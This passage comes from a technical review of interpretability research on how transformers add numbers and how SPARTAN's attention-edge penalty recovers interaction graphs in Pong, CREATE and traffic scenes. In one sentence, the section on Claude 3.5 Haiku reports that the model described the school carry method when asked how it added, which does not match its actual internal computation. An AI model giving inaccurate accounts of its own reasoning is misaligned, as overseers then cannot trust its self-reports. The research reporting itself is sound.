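Adding also requires the network to compute the sum from the digits it has read, and the MLPs probably do most of that computation. When the units digits are 7 and 6, the attention head for the units place outputs a weighted sum of two value vectors, which a later component has to convert into the output digit 3. The MLP might contain something close to a table of the hundred possible digit pairs, or it might represent the sum as a quantity and subtract ten if it exceeds nine. Both methods produce the same attention pattern.

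A network that looks up digit sums in a table and one that adds quantities would behave differently on a digit pair missing from training. A researcher could leave out every sum with 7 above 6 in the units column, then test the network on 47 + 56. The table would have no entry for this pair, but a network that adds quantities could still get the units digit, 3. This matters for whether the sparse adder is legible, because someone who has only the attention pattern can't predict which will happen.

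The MLPs of layers 2 and 3 also remain in use when those layers have no open edges. Draye and colleagues do not explain what the last two layers do. The layers may do nothing, they may finish the arithmetic at each position, or layer 2 may handle the chain of carries.

The pattern doesn't show what an edge conveys. Calling the edge from the units place to the tens place a "carry" is an interpretation. When the units digits are 7 and 6, the value vector on that edge could represent a single yes or no, the sum 13, or the two digits separately. In the last case the tens place would be repeating the units addition, which doesn't happen in the school method. Comparing value vectors across different units digits would test this. Of the 100 ordered pairs of units digits, 45 sum to ten or more, and if the edge conveys only a carry, its value vectors should be nearly identical for all 45.

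It is even possible that the value vector contributes nothing except a fixed "add one", and that the gate makes the decision. The key at the units place, which helps to set the gate's score, can depend on the two digits that it read in layer 0. Suppose training arrives at a score of

10 × (sum of the units digits − 9.5)

The gate opens with a probability of 0.7% for a sum of 9, where the score is −5, and 99.3% for a sum of 10, where the score is 5. It therefore compares the sum with ten without an MLP. Draye and colleagues' descriptions fit either possibility. They write in the caption that the model attends to the carry in layer 1, and in the text that the second layer computes it.

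To test whether opening the edge is enough to signal a carry, a researcher could force the gate open on 43 + 56, which has no carry, and give the edge the softmax weight it has on a sum with one. If the tens digit changes from 9 to 0, opening the edge is enough. If the digit stays at 9, the value vector must distinguish sums with a carry from sums without one.

A missing edge also carries information. The tens digit depends on the units column, since 21 + 34 is 55 but 21 + 39 is 60. Yet the picture for 21 + 34 has no open edges from the units column to the tens place. The network has to treat the missing carry edge as "no carry" and leave the tens sum unchanged. Someone who looked only at this picture would wrongly conclude that the two columns are independent.

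The penalty encourages this arrangement because an edge that opens only for a carry adds an average of 0.45 of an edge to the penalty, instead of a full one. The sparse adder's method therefore consists partly of rules about when its edges open, which no single picture can show. The task is small enough that a researcher can test these rules on all 10,000 sums, checking that the carry edge opens on the 4,500 where the units digits add up to ten or more and stays closed on the other 5,500.

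### Gaps in the evidence

Draye and colleagues present the addition models as a small toy experiment in a paper mostly about language models. The appendix illustrates well what a sparse attention pattern can look like, but its evidence that the penalty leads networks to learn school addition has several gaps.

Draye and colleagues state that both models predict the sum correctly, but they omit the most important figure, the share of sums each model gets right. A network with no route from the units digits to the hundreds place could still answer every sum correctly except the 450 in which the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry. It would score 95.5%, and a handful of examples would probably show no errors. Its attention pattern would also be tidier than that of a network that gets those sums right.

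A penalty of fixed strength could produce such a network. Suppose the hundreds place has received the sum of the tens digits, which is 9, but nothing about the units. Its best prediction gives 0 a probability of 55% and 1 a probability of 45%, for a cross-entropy of about 0.69. This happens on a tenth of all sums, so the average loss rises by about 0.069. On the two-places route, an edge to the units place would remove this loss, but it opens on 45% of sums. The edge therefore removes more loss than it adds in penalty only if the penalty per edge is below 0.069/0.45, or about 0.15 (taking the loss as a total over the digits of the answer). Above that level, training favours dropping the edge and accepting the errors. On the route that reads the tens digits first, the edge opens a tenth as often, so the limit is about 1.5.

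The appendix doesn't give the strength of the penalty or results for other strengths. Varying the strength would show whether the column pattern appears over a wide range or only at one setting, and which sums fail first as the penalty increases. The language-model experiments partly avoid this problem because they fix a target for the loss instead.

Draye and colleagues also report one model of each kind. Networks that start from different random weights can reach different solutions, and four routes to the hundreds digit allow considerable variation. If ten sparse adders all used the same edges, that would be good evidence that the penalty favours one method. If some used the chain and others read all four digits, each might still be easy to interpret, but the inductive bias would be weaker than the single example suggests.

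A count of open edges would also be useful. An adder designed by hand to use the chain would open four edges in layer 0 on every sum, plus an average of 0.45 for the carry into the tens place and 0.495 for the carry into the hundreds place. The total is about 4.9 edges, or 1.5% of the 324 on the nine-token layout. A trained model that needed twenty edges would still look sparse next to the standard model, but it would be doing something the column account doesn't explain.

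The appendix contains no ablation or patching of the addition models, so the attention patterns are the only evidence of how the models add. These patterns don't show that an open edge affects the answer. The penalty makes an effect likely over training as a whole, but only an intervention can confirm that the edge matters for a particular sum.

Two-digit addition can't show whether the penalty still leads to a readable pattern when the method with the fewest edges doesn't fit in the network, but longer numbers could. A chain of carries moves up one column per layer, after one layer to collect the digits, so four layers can add three-digit numbers by this method, but not all four-digit ones. In 4447 + 5556 = 10003, the carry from the units passes through every column, and the chain would need five layers. A four-layer network trained on four-digit numbers would fail on such sums unless it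 found another method. For example, each place could read from all the lower places in one layer, which takes up to ten edges instead of the chain's four.

Most of these tests would take little compute, because the models have four layers with one head each and there are only 10,000 possible sums. Draye and colleagues promise to release their code and model weights. If the release includes the addition models, other researchers could run many of the tests without training anything.

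### Penalising during training and afterwards

Draye and colleagues trained the sparse adder with the penalty from the beginning, so it never had a dense method to replace. They applied the penalty to the paper's language models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, only after ordinary training had finished. The caption of the paper's opening figure can obscure this difference, because it describes the post-training procedure directly beneath the two addition patterns.

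The addition experiment therefore differs from the language-model experiments in more than scale. Draye and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, where they leave open whether penalising edges during training would give simpler or qualitatively different circuits.

A difference is plausible. Suppose a standard adder has learned to let the hundreds place read all four digits, and further training then penalises its edges. The chain would need only one edge into the hundreds place, but the network can't switch to it in a single step. The tens place must first learn to signal an overflow, the hundreds place must open an edge to it in layer 2, and the later MLPs must learn to use the signal. Until all this works, the four old edges have to stay open to keep the loss down, and the new one adds to the penalty. Gradient descent might therefore keep the old method and close only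 the edges that contribute nothing.

A network that starts from random weights has no previously learned method to interfere, but the penalty may close edges before the network has learned to use them. Which procedure gives the simpler result may well depend on the task and on how the penalty changes over time. The penalty was fixed only in the adder experiments. Draye and colleagues found it helpful to add a term that keeps the sparse language model's predictions close to those of the original. This term preserves the model's behaviour but does not directly constrain how the model produces it.

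The main reason to add the penalty after training is to save compute. Draye and colleagues want a method that works on existing models without repeating the original training. Gao and colleagues, who train their weight-sparse models from scratch, call them "extremely expensive to train and deploy" and think it unlikely that anyone will pretrain frontier models this way. Their estimate is for sparse weights and doesn't carry over directly to sparse attention. But any penalty that has to act from the first step requires training a new model, even if the gates themselves add little compute.

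Training an adder takes little compute, so a researcher could test the two approaches directly. They could train the standard adder further with the penalty until it is as accurate as the adder that was sparse from the start, then compare the edges each uses on 47 + 56. If both used the same edges across several random initialisations, the toy example would support sparse post-training much better. If the post-trained adder kept a reduced version of its old method, researchers could learn more from it about the standard model, though its attention pattern might be harder to read.

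## How models trained without the penalty add numbers

Draye and colleagues found it extremely hard to work out how their standard adder works. But other researchers have explained in some detail how small transformers trained without a penalty on attention edges add numbers. Large language models are harder to explain, and the methods researchers have described in them look little like column addition.

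### A one-layer adder and its predicted failure

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. Each digit is a token, and the model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on a carry from the units.

They break addition into three small jobs for each column: add the two digits and keep the last digit of the result, check whether the column produces a carry, and check whether it sums to exactly 9. A column that sums to 9 produces no carry of its own but passes on one that arrives from the right. By their account, the model finds the thousands digit of the answer as follows:

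1. One head reads the two thousands digits and adds them.
2. Another head reads the two hundreds digits and determines whether they produce a carry, sum to 9 or do neither.
3. The remaining head reads the two tens digits and determines whether they produce a carry.
4. The MLP combines the three results.

The MLP has to handle 60 combinations of ten possible sums, three states of the hundreds column and two states of the tens column. Quirke and Barez believe it has memorised the right digit for each combination, but acknowledge they have not proven this experimentally.

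They tested the rest by ablation. Removing the attention output at one token position at a time showed that the calculation happens at only six of the 18 positions, starting at the equals sign, and that each of these positions mainly affects one answer digit. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the adding head with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. (The appendix numbers the heads differently and gives a loss of 4.7, but there too a single head matters.)

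The account also implies that the network should struggle when a carry has to pass through more than one column. In 555 + 445 = 1000, the units produce a carry, and the tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so the carry should reach the thousands place. But the network computes the thousands digit using only information about the hundreds and tens. Neither column overflows without the carry from the units, so the network has no sign that a carry will reach the thousands place. Quirke and Barez found high loss on such sums and low loss on sums like 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through a single column. A second model, with a different random seed, optimiser and answer format, had the same weakness. These errors are better evidence for the account than correct answers are, because a network that used the school method would not make them.

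The computation they describe needs few attention edges. With six positions, three heads and two digits per head, it uses at most 36 of the 513 edges available in an 18-token sequence. The main pattern is visible without a penalty on the other edges.

Quirke and Barez chose three heads because that made the attention pattern easiest to interpret. When they trained a version with two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits at once, and with four, two heads appeared to share one task. The adders of Draye and colleagues have one head per layer, so tasks cannot be divided among heads within a layer. This may explain part of the disorder in their standard model. Training that model with three heads per layer would test this and take little compute.

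### Deeper adders and subtraction

Training the one-layer model on more cascades made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss, and neither did adding heads. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that the smallest architecture that reduced the loss substantially had two layers of three heads. They trained 46 small models, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and enriched 60% of the training data with difficult cases. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions.

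In their account of the deeper models, each column has one of three states: it certainly produces a carry, it certainly doesn't, or it sums to 9 and is uncertain. An uncertain column takes the state of the column to its right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units certainly carry, so all three columns carry and the answer, 1001, starts with a 1. The method works from left to right and is exact for numbers of any length. Subtraction works the same way with borrowing, except that a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal.

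The same sum reveals a discrepancy in the account of the one-layer model. Quirke and colleagues report that a one-layer model answers 555 + 446 with 0901, which is the result if each column receives only the carry that its immediate neighbour produces by itself. The pseudocode in the first paper also lets a carry pass through one column that sums to 9, and working through it by hand gives 0001. Both descriptions correctly predict that the model fails on this sum, but only the simpler one predicts the wrong answer it gives. The models behind the two papers may differ in detail, but comparing wrong answers is clearly a better way to test such descriptions than comparing losses.

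The researchers automatically searched the deeper models for components that read the right digits in the right order and whose removal had the expected effect. They found the same set of functions in all 27 accurate models that can add, although different heads performed them in different models. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components (each a head or an MLP at one token position) and replaced the others with their averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy. When they instead used activations from other prompts as replacements, a harsher test, it retained 62%. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen components preserved none of the accuracy in either test.

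They also used activation patching on four models. Swapping in an activation that differed only in the carry changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, led to one correction. The written algorithm resolves all carries by the equals sign, but the probes detected the resolved carry only later, around the point where the model needs each answer digit.

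Backup components were the biggest problem for the search. In a six-digit model trained on both addition and subtraction, the components the search identified preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer, and 37% on those with a negative one. The search missed several heads that deliver the borrow because removing any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring about ten components raised accuracy to at least 94%.

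A person can work out how a small model trained without a sparsity penalty adds numbers, but doing so took a good hypothesis, an automated search and a correction for backups. A penalty on attention edges might save some of the work on backups, but not the work of explaining the MLP.

### Adding on a circle

Finding the units digit of a sum is an example of modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Clocks add hours the same way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 240°, the position of 8.

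A network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

with a similar formula for the sine. This is the "Clock" algorithm. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some transformers use another method for the same task, which they named "Pizza". Its first step is to add the two points on the circle as vectors, which is easy for a network. For 3 and 5 the result points to 120°, halfway between them, and the network then has to double this angle to reach 240°.

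The formula behind the first step is

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

The first cosine on the right depends on the difference between the two numbers, which should not affect their sum. If the numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a clock, the vectors cancel and leave no direction. A network that uses this method needs several circles that rotate at different speeds, so that a pair that cancels on one doesn't cancel on the others. One can therefore test which method a network uses by checking whether the signal from a single circle weakens for nearly opposite pairs, as it should with Pizza but not with an exact Clock.

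The evidence for Clock is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the multiplication of cosines inside the network. For Pizza, they cite Yip and colleagues (2024), who later found that the MLP doubles the angle using a form of numerical integration.

A penalty on attention edges would not obviously favour either method, because both need the final position to receive the two numbers. The methods differ in what they do with the numbers afterwards.

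### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock algorithm in three general language models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models treat each of these numbers as a single token, so "36 + 59 =" has four tokens.

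They propose that the models represent a number *a* by nine quantities, which are *a* itself and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine for T = 10 place *a* on a circle that repeats every ten steps, so its position gives the units digit. The T = 2 circle distinguishes odd from even. Together with the linear component, *a* itself, the circles form a generalised helix. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) supports the choice of periods in another model, GPT-2. It reports that a simple linear readout from GPT-2's number tokens recovers the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly, but does no better than chance for 7 or 9.

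Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by running GPT-J on sums with a different first number and patching in the first number's activation from the correct prompt. At the best layer, the full activation raised the logit of the correct answer by 8.34, and a reconstruction from the nine helix quantities raised it by 7.21. The nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. The helix is therefore a good description of what the model uses for addition, although it did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on three of the five other tasks they tried.

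In GPT-J, they then traced the calculation through the layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices of both numbers to the final token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19–27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Twenty of the model's 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. The model still completed 80% of the prompts when 99% of the neurons were replaced with their average values.

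Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that all three models use the Clock algorithm because a helix for the sum appears on the final token. But the helix may not show how a model got its answer, since a model that represents every number as a helix might well represent 95 that way even if it had looked the answer up in a table. Knowing how the MLPs perform step 2 would settle the matter, but they say that they do not know exactly how this happens. They suspect that the MLPs use the cosine formula above but could not find it in the model. The helix for the sum also explains less of the behaviour of Llama, the most accurate of the three, and they suggest that Clock may be one of several methods working together.

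### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reaches a conclusion that seems incompatible with this one. It argues that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. The bag is a large collection of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

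They first used activation patching to find a circuit for each of the four basic operations. Replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and late layers. They then automatically compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts each rule covers, and assigned the neuron to a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. They found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

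A matching activation pattern doesn't prove that a neuron has the proposed role, so Nikankin and colleagues ablated the neurons for one rule at a time and compared accuracy on prompts that the rule covers with accuracy on other prompts. They conclude that the combined rules explain most of the models' accuracy. They also found the rules at earlier stages of training, gradually approaching their final form. This counts against the idea that the model first learned another method and later replaced it.

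Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. Part of it may come from describing the same mechanism at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input follows a cosine with period 10 that peaks when a + b ends in 5. The MLP's nonlinear function suppresses low values, so the neuron responds mainly to sums ending in or near 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would call this a reading from the helix, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a heuristic. Similarly, a cosine with period 100 stays above half its maximum for about 33 consecutive sums, which looks much like a rule that detects sums within a range.

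The two accounts only partly fit together, however. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 does not respond again between 250 and 280, so a circle with period 100 cannot explain it by itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance of the same neurons' real inputs, so the neurons may also follow other kinds of rules. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

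### One sum, several methods

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, uses such rules together. Quirke and colleagues contrast it with their own models because its circuits combine lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. For 36 + 59, one path uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. A parallel path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets roughly 92. Together, these results give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

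Researchers tested this account by suppressing the internal signal for "ends in 6", which changed the model's answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the estimate comes from a separate path, and the units digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but the same reasoning predicts 92. The results therefore support the separation of the two paths more strongly than they support this explanation of the exact wrong digits. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its output described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

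This table compares how the methods arrive at 95. The rules in the bag-of-heuristics row illustrate the general type.

| Method | How it gets 95 | Separate carry? |
|---|---|---|
| School addition | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1; then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Yes |
| Small adder with digit tokens | the tens sum to 8, so the hundreds digit is 0; the units carry, so the tens digit is 9; the units digit is 5 | Yes |
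| Clock | on the circle of ten, 216° + 324° ends at 180°, which is 5; on the circle of a hundred, 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which is 95 | No |
| Bag of heuristics | rules such as "the sum ends in 5" and "the sum is between 90 and 100" all raise the score of 95 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | the sum ends in 5 and is near 92 | No |

The sparse adder of Draye and colleagues belongs with the first two methods if they have interpreted its attention pattern correctly. Its tens place would read the digits 3 and 5 in layer 0 and a carry from the units in layer 1.

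The other methods don't need a carry because they don't treat the tens as a separate column. On the circle of a hundred, the position for 95 already includes the ten that comes from 6 + 9. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error gives the wrong number. On the circle of ten they are 36° apart, so the units digit is much easier to read correctly. A model can combine the two by taking the magnitude from the large circle and the last digit from the small one, which is close to what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. If its estimate of the magnitude is off by more than about five, its answer should be wrong by ten, such as 85 or 105. A column adder that loses a carry also gives 85, but nothing similar would make it give 105. The pattern of errors could help distinguish the methods without access to the model's activations.

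Attention edges reveal very little about how these models add, because the arithmetic takes place mostly in the MLPs at the final token. In the four-token prompt, that token has to receive information about 36 and 59, and relatively few heads supply it. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that only a few heads matter and that each copies from a single position. A version of GPT-J with as few attention edges as possible might have one edge from each number to the equals sign, and those edges would be equally consistent with Clock, a bag of heuristics and a complete table of sums.

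### What could explain the difference

The large models split numbers into tokens differently from the sparse adder, were trained on general text without a penalty on attention edges, and perform many other tasks. Because the models differ in all these ways at once, comparing them after training can't show which difference matters.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models with single-digit tokens and models with multi-digit tokens solve fundamentally different tasks. To answer 347 + 231, a Llama 3 model must produce 578 in one step, while a Gemma 2 model produces 5 first and can work out the other digits later. The results in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) fit this argument. Probes trained on Llama 3's activations could recover all three answer digits before the model produced any output. In Gemma and Mistral, which use single-digit tokens, probes recovered the first digit accurately,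 but their accuracy on the last digit stayed below 24%. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation.

Two controlled experiments compared ways of tokenising numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition with the same architecture, data and optimiser, varying only whether a number was one token or three. Tokenisation affected both accuracy and the course of training, mostly through the tokens of the answer. *Convergent Evolution* reports a similar comparison on six-digit addition, in which a model that split each number into two three-digit tokens learned periodic representations with periods 2, 5 and 10, but a model that treated most numbers as one token did not.

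Tokenisation alone can therefore change how a model represents numbers. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in models that treat small numbers as single tokens, while single tokens prevented periodic representations in the six-digit experiment, so using single tokens does not by itself determine whether a model learns a periodic representation. One possible reason for the difference is that there are up to a million six-digit numbers, so a model rarely sees any particular one. Another is that language models have to split longer numbers into several tokens, which may encourage a representation that they then also use for short ones. Neither experiment traced the full calculation, and a difference in representation does not establish a difference in algorithm.

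There is less evidence about the effect of training data. Quirke and colleagues trained their models only on arithmetic, using fresh examples at every step and deliberately overrepresenting long carries. A language model's training data has sums scattered through ordinary text, and approximate rules may be good enough for most of them. This could plausibly explain why language models use a bag of heuristics, but none of these studies trained otherwise identical models on the two kinds of data and compared their methods. The closest result is that training the one-layer adder on extra cascades did not fix its errors, which shows that better data can't make up for a missing layer.

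In a small experiment, Quirke and colleagues also copied a trained addition model into a larger network and trained that network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the inherited components were then also used for subtraction. In one example, 42 of the 48 still served addition, and 40 also served subtractions with a positive answer. The model kept its method for carrying, but individual components became harder to label because they now did several jobs. Subtraction is closely related to addition, so this is weak evidence of what happens when a model must also translate, write code and recall facts. Nikankin and colleagues found less sharing in Llama3-8B, where roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

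Comparing Draye and colleagues' two adders comes closest to isolating the penalty's effect, but how the standard one adds is still unknown. Quirke and colleagues' dense adders suggest that it could use the same columns and carries as the penalised one, along with a lot of irrelevant attention. If it does, the penalty made an existing method visible without changing it.

A single experiment could separate the effect of tokenisation from that of the penalty. Researchers could train four small transformers on the same sums, with numbers as digits or as whole tokens, and with or without a penalty on attention edges, then trace how each model adds. If both digit models added by column and both whole-number models used circles or heuristics, tokenisation would explain the method, and the penalty would explain only how easy the method was to see. If the penalty changed the method while the tokens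 stayed the same, that would be direct evidence for the inductive bias that the sparse adder is supposed to illustrate.

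## Predicting moving objects: checking learned edges against known causes

An adder can use many different sets of edges to add two numbers correctly, so its edges can't be marked right or wrong. Edges learned from a simulated physical scene can be, because the scene's programmer knows which objects affect each other at every moment. Lei and colleagues used such scenes when they introduced the penalty on attention edges. Their model, SPARTAN, predicts the next state of the objects in a scene from their current state. Each object is a single token, so an attention edge between two tokens represents one object's influence on another.

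The SPARTAN paper appeared online in 2024, and a revised version was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2025. The first abstract uses the term "local causal structures" for what SPARTAN learns. The revised abstract mostly uses "interaction structures", a more cautious term that fits the evidence better.

### Two billiard balls

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each thing it affects. For ten balls on a billiard table, a graph of the whole game needs all 90 possible arrows, since any ball may hit any other at some point. This global graph is correct but contains almost no useful information.

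A local causal graph contains only the arrows that are active in the current state. Two balls far apart have no arrow between them, but when they are about to collide, each one's next position depends on the other, so the graph gains an arrow in each direction. Formally, the arrow from i to j disappears if, for all states close to the current one, i makes no difference to j's next state once j's other causes are known.

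Gates suit this definition because they open and close with the input. The phrase "close to the current one" matters because even a closed gate depends on where the distant ball is. To keep the gate closed, the network has to compare its query with that ball's key, which encodes the ball's position. Moving the ball slightly changes nothing, but moving it into the other ball's path should open the gate.

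### Why a cost per edge should find the causes

Earlier work had proposed reading the local graph from an ordinary transformer by keeping the attention weights above a threshold. But the true cause may not have the largest weight. If a ball's next position depends only on one other ball, but the transformer gives that other ball a weight of 0.15 and a wall 0.4, any threshold low enough to keep the other ball also keeps the wall.

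With a penalty on each edge, a network that reads from both the ball and the wall incurs two penalties and predicts no better than one that reads only from the ball. A network that reads from neither incurs no penalty but gets collisions wrong. Lei and colleagues conclude that the network with only the correct edge has the lowest training loss.

That conclusion holds only if training finds the best solution and the true cause is the only source of the information. In the video game Pong, each paddle follows the ball, so the left paddle's height is a rough guide to the ball's height. A network could predict the right paddle by reading from the left one, and the penalty would be the same as for reading from the ball, so the ball's only advantage is greater accuracy. Lei and colleagues' training data helps because it includes altered versions of the game. In one version the left paddle moves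 away from the ball, and a network that relied on the left paddle would need a separate rule for that version.

Rare causes are less of a problem than they may seem, because an edge is penalised only when it is open. A collision that happens in 2% of frames has little effect on the average loss, but an edge that opens only in those frames raises the average number of penalised edges by just 0.02. The main difficulty is learning when to open the edge.

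### Influence through more than one layer

Edges chain across layers, so a list of the open edges in each layer can miss a cause. Suppose a green ball reads from a red one in layer 1 of a two-layer network, and a blue ball reads from the green one in layer 2. Red can then affect the prediction for blue, although neither layer has an edge between red and blue.

Lei and colleagues deal with this by counting paths. They write the gates of layer l as a grid Aˡ, with a 1 wherever the token in that row reads from the token in that column. They then add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal, because the residual stream carries every token's own vector forward. Multiplying the layers gives the path matrix:

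Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

Each entry is the number of paths from the column's token to the row's token. (The 2024 text starts the product at layer L + 1, apparently a slip. Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, reuse the model and multiply over layers 1 to L.) For the three balls the result is

| Reader | from red | from green | from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
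| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the bottom left corner represents the indirect route from red to blue. If the two edges swap layers, so that blue reads from green before green reads from red, that entry becomes 0. The number of edges is the same, but the information from red reaches green too late for blue to get it.

SPARTAN's penalty is the expected sum of all entries in this matrix. For their language models, Draye and colleagues instead add up the open edges in each layer, and the two penalties can favour different networks. If ten objects all need to influence each other, connecting them directly in a single layer takes 90 edges and adds 90 paths. Alternatively, one object can serve as a hub that reads from the other nine in layer 1, and those nine can then read from the hub in layer 2. This takes only 18 edges but adds 99 paths. The hub's edge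 penalty is therefore one fifth of that for direct connections, while its path penalty is slightly higher.

The very low edge counts in the language models therefore don't mean that few tokens influence the output, because a small number of edges can connect many tokens through hubs. The simpler penalty may have a practical reason, since the number of paths can grow exponentially with depth. If a token reads from itself through attention as well as the residual connection in each of 32 layers, it has 2³² paths to itself, about four billion.

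### How close the learned graphs come

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in three settings.

- **Interventional Pong** has four objects: two paddles, the ball and the score. The ball affects the paddles all the time, because they follow it. A paddle affects the ball only when they collide, and the ball affects the score only when it crosses the left or right boundary.
- **CREATE** is a two-dimensional physics simulator. Its scenes contain three balls, a wall, a ladder that balls can climb and a cannon that launches them.
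- **Traffic** uses real driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, each with about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines. The model sees up to one second of movement and predicts the next nine seconds for one vehicle.

They compared SPARTAN with a transformer without the penalty and, in the two simulated settings, with a model that learns one fixed graph for all frames. Their measure of accuracy for the graphs is the structural Hamming distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one graph into another. A learned graph with one false arrow and one missing arrow is at distance 2. The 2024 version gives these averages, for which lower is better throughout:

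| | Interventional Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the reference graph: SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Distance: transformer without penalty | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| Distance: fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |
| Prediction error: SPARTAN | 8.60 | 246.6 | 0.52 |
| Prediction error: transformer without penalty | 8.83 | 265.5 | 0.51 |
| Prediction error: fixed graph | 11.36 | 277.4 | – |

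The penalty barely affected accuracy. SPARTAN predicted slightly better than the transformer in both simulated settings and slightly worse in traffic. Its graphs were also closer to the reference than the transformer's, with a distance about 76% lower in Pong, 81% in CREATE and 35% in traffic. One of the transformer's false arrows in Pong ran from the score to the ball.

Lei and colleagues gave the transformer an advantage by choosing the attention threshold that produced the smallest distance to the true graphs, which nobody could do in practice without already knowing those graphs. Even so, its best score in Pong was 6.37, which is hard to explain. A high enough threshold removes every arrow, and a graph with no arrows should score a little over 2, because most frames of Pong have two arrows, from the ball to each paddle. If the distance also counts which objects an altered rule affects,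 an empty graph might score about 3. Either the search did not include thresholds high enough to remove every arrow, or the distance includes something else.

An empty graph is also a stronger baseline than the transformer. In Pong, SPARTAN's distance of 1.51 is better than the empty graph's 2 or 3, but the margin is far smaller than the one over the transformer in the table. In CREATE, objects affect each other mainly on contact, so many of the true graphs may be almost empty, and it is unclear whether SPARTAN's distance of 1.17 is better than an empty graph's. Separate counts of missing and false arrows would answer this, but the 2024 version reports only the two combined.

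Nobody knows the true graph of a real street, so the traffic result compares learned edges with human labels from the benchmark *CausalAgents* (2022). Labellers marked every road user whose presence influences the human driver in any way. They had to judge this by watching, since nobody can rerun the drive with one car missing. Lei and colleagues call the labels subjective and treat them only as a qualitative reference. A distance of 6.84 therefore measures disagreement with human judgement, and some of that disagreement may be the labellers' error.

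### Removing objects that should not matter

In another test, for each object, Lei and colleagues removed everything from the scene that is not among its causes in the reference graph, then measured the percentage change in prediction error, whether up or down. If a model uses only the true causes, its error should barely change.

*CausalAgents* introduced this test for traffic and found changes of 25–38% in the models it examined. Lei and colleagues' ordinary transformer falls in the same range, at 32.8%. In *CausalAgents*, training on scenes with such vehicles already removed reduced the change to 22%. Lei and colleagues report a still smaller change for SPARTAN, without any such training. They also tried letting each token attend only to its nearest neighbours, which helped less than the penalty did, probably because a car far ahead may matter while a close one in the opposite lane does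 not.

In CREATE, the transformer's error changed by 138% and the fixed graph's by about 74%. SPARTAN was the most robust of the three. In Pong, where the true graph hardly varies between frames, the fixed graph's error changed by only about 22%.

This is better evidence that the penalty changes what the network does than the distances are. Part of the scattered attention in the standard adder may be unused, but here the ordinary transformer's predictions did depend on irrelevant objects. Some of the effect may come from the unfamiliarity of scenes with objects removed, since a model that has always seen four objects in Pong may predict badly with three. SPARTAN's predictions also changed somewhat. It might have kept a few false edges, or the missing objects might have affected it through the softmax denominator, which includes tokens behind closed gates. The test does not separate these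 explanations.

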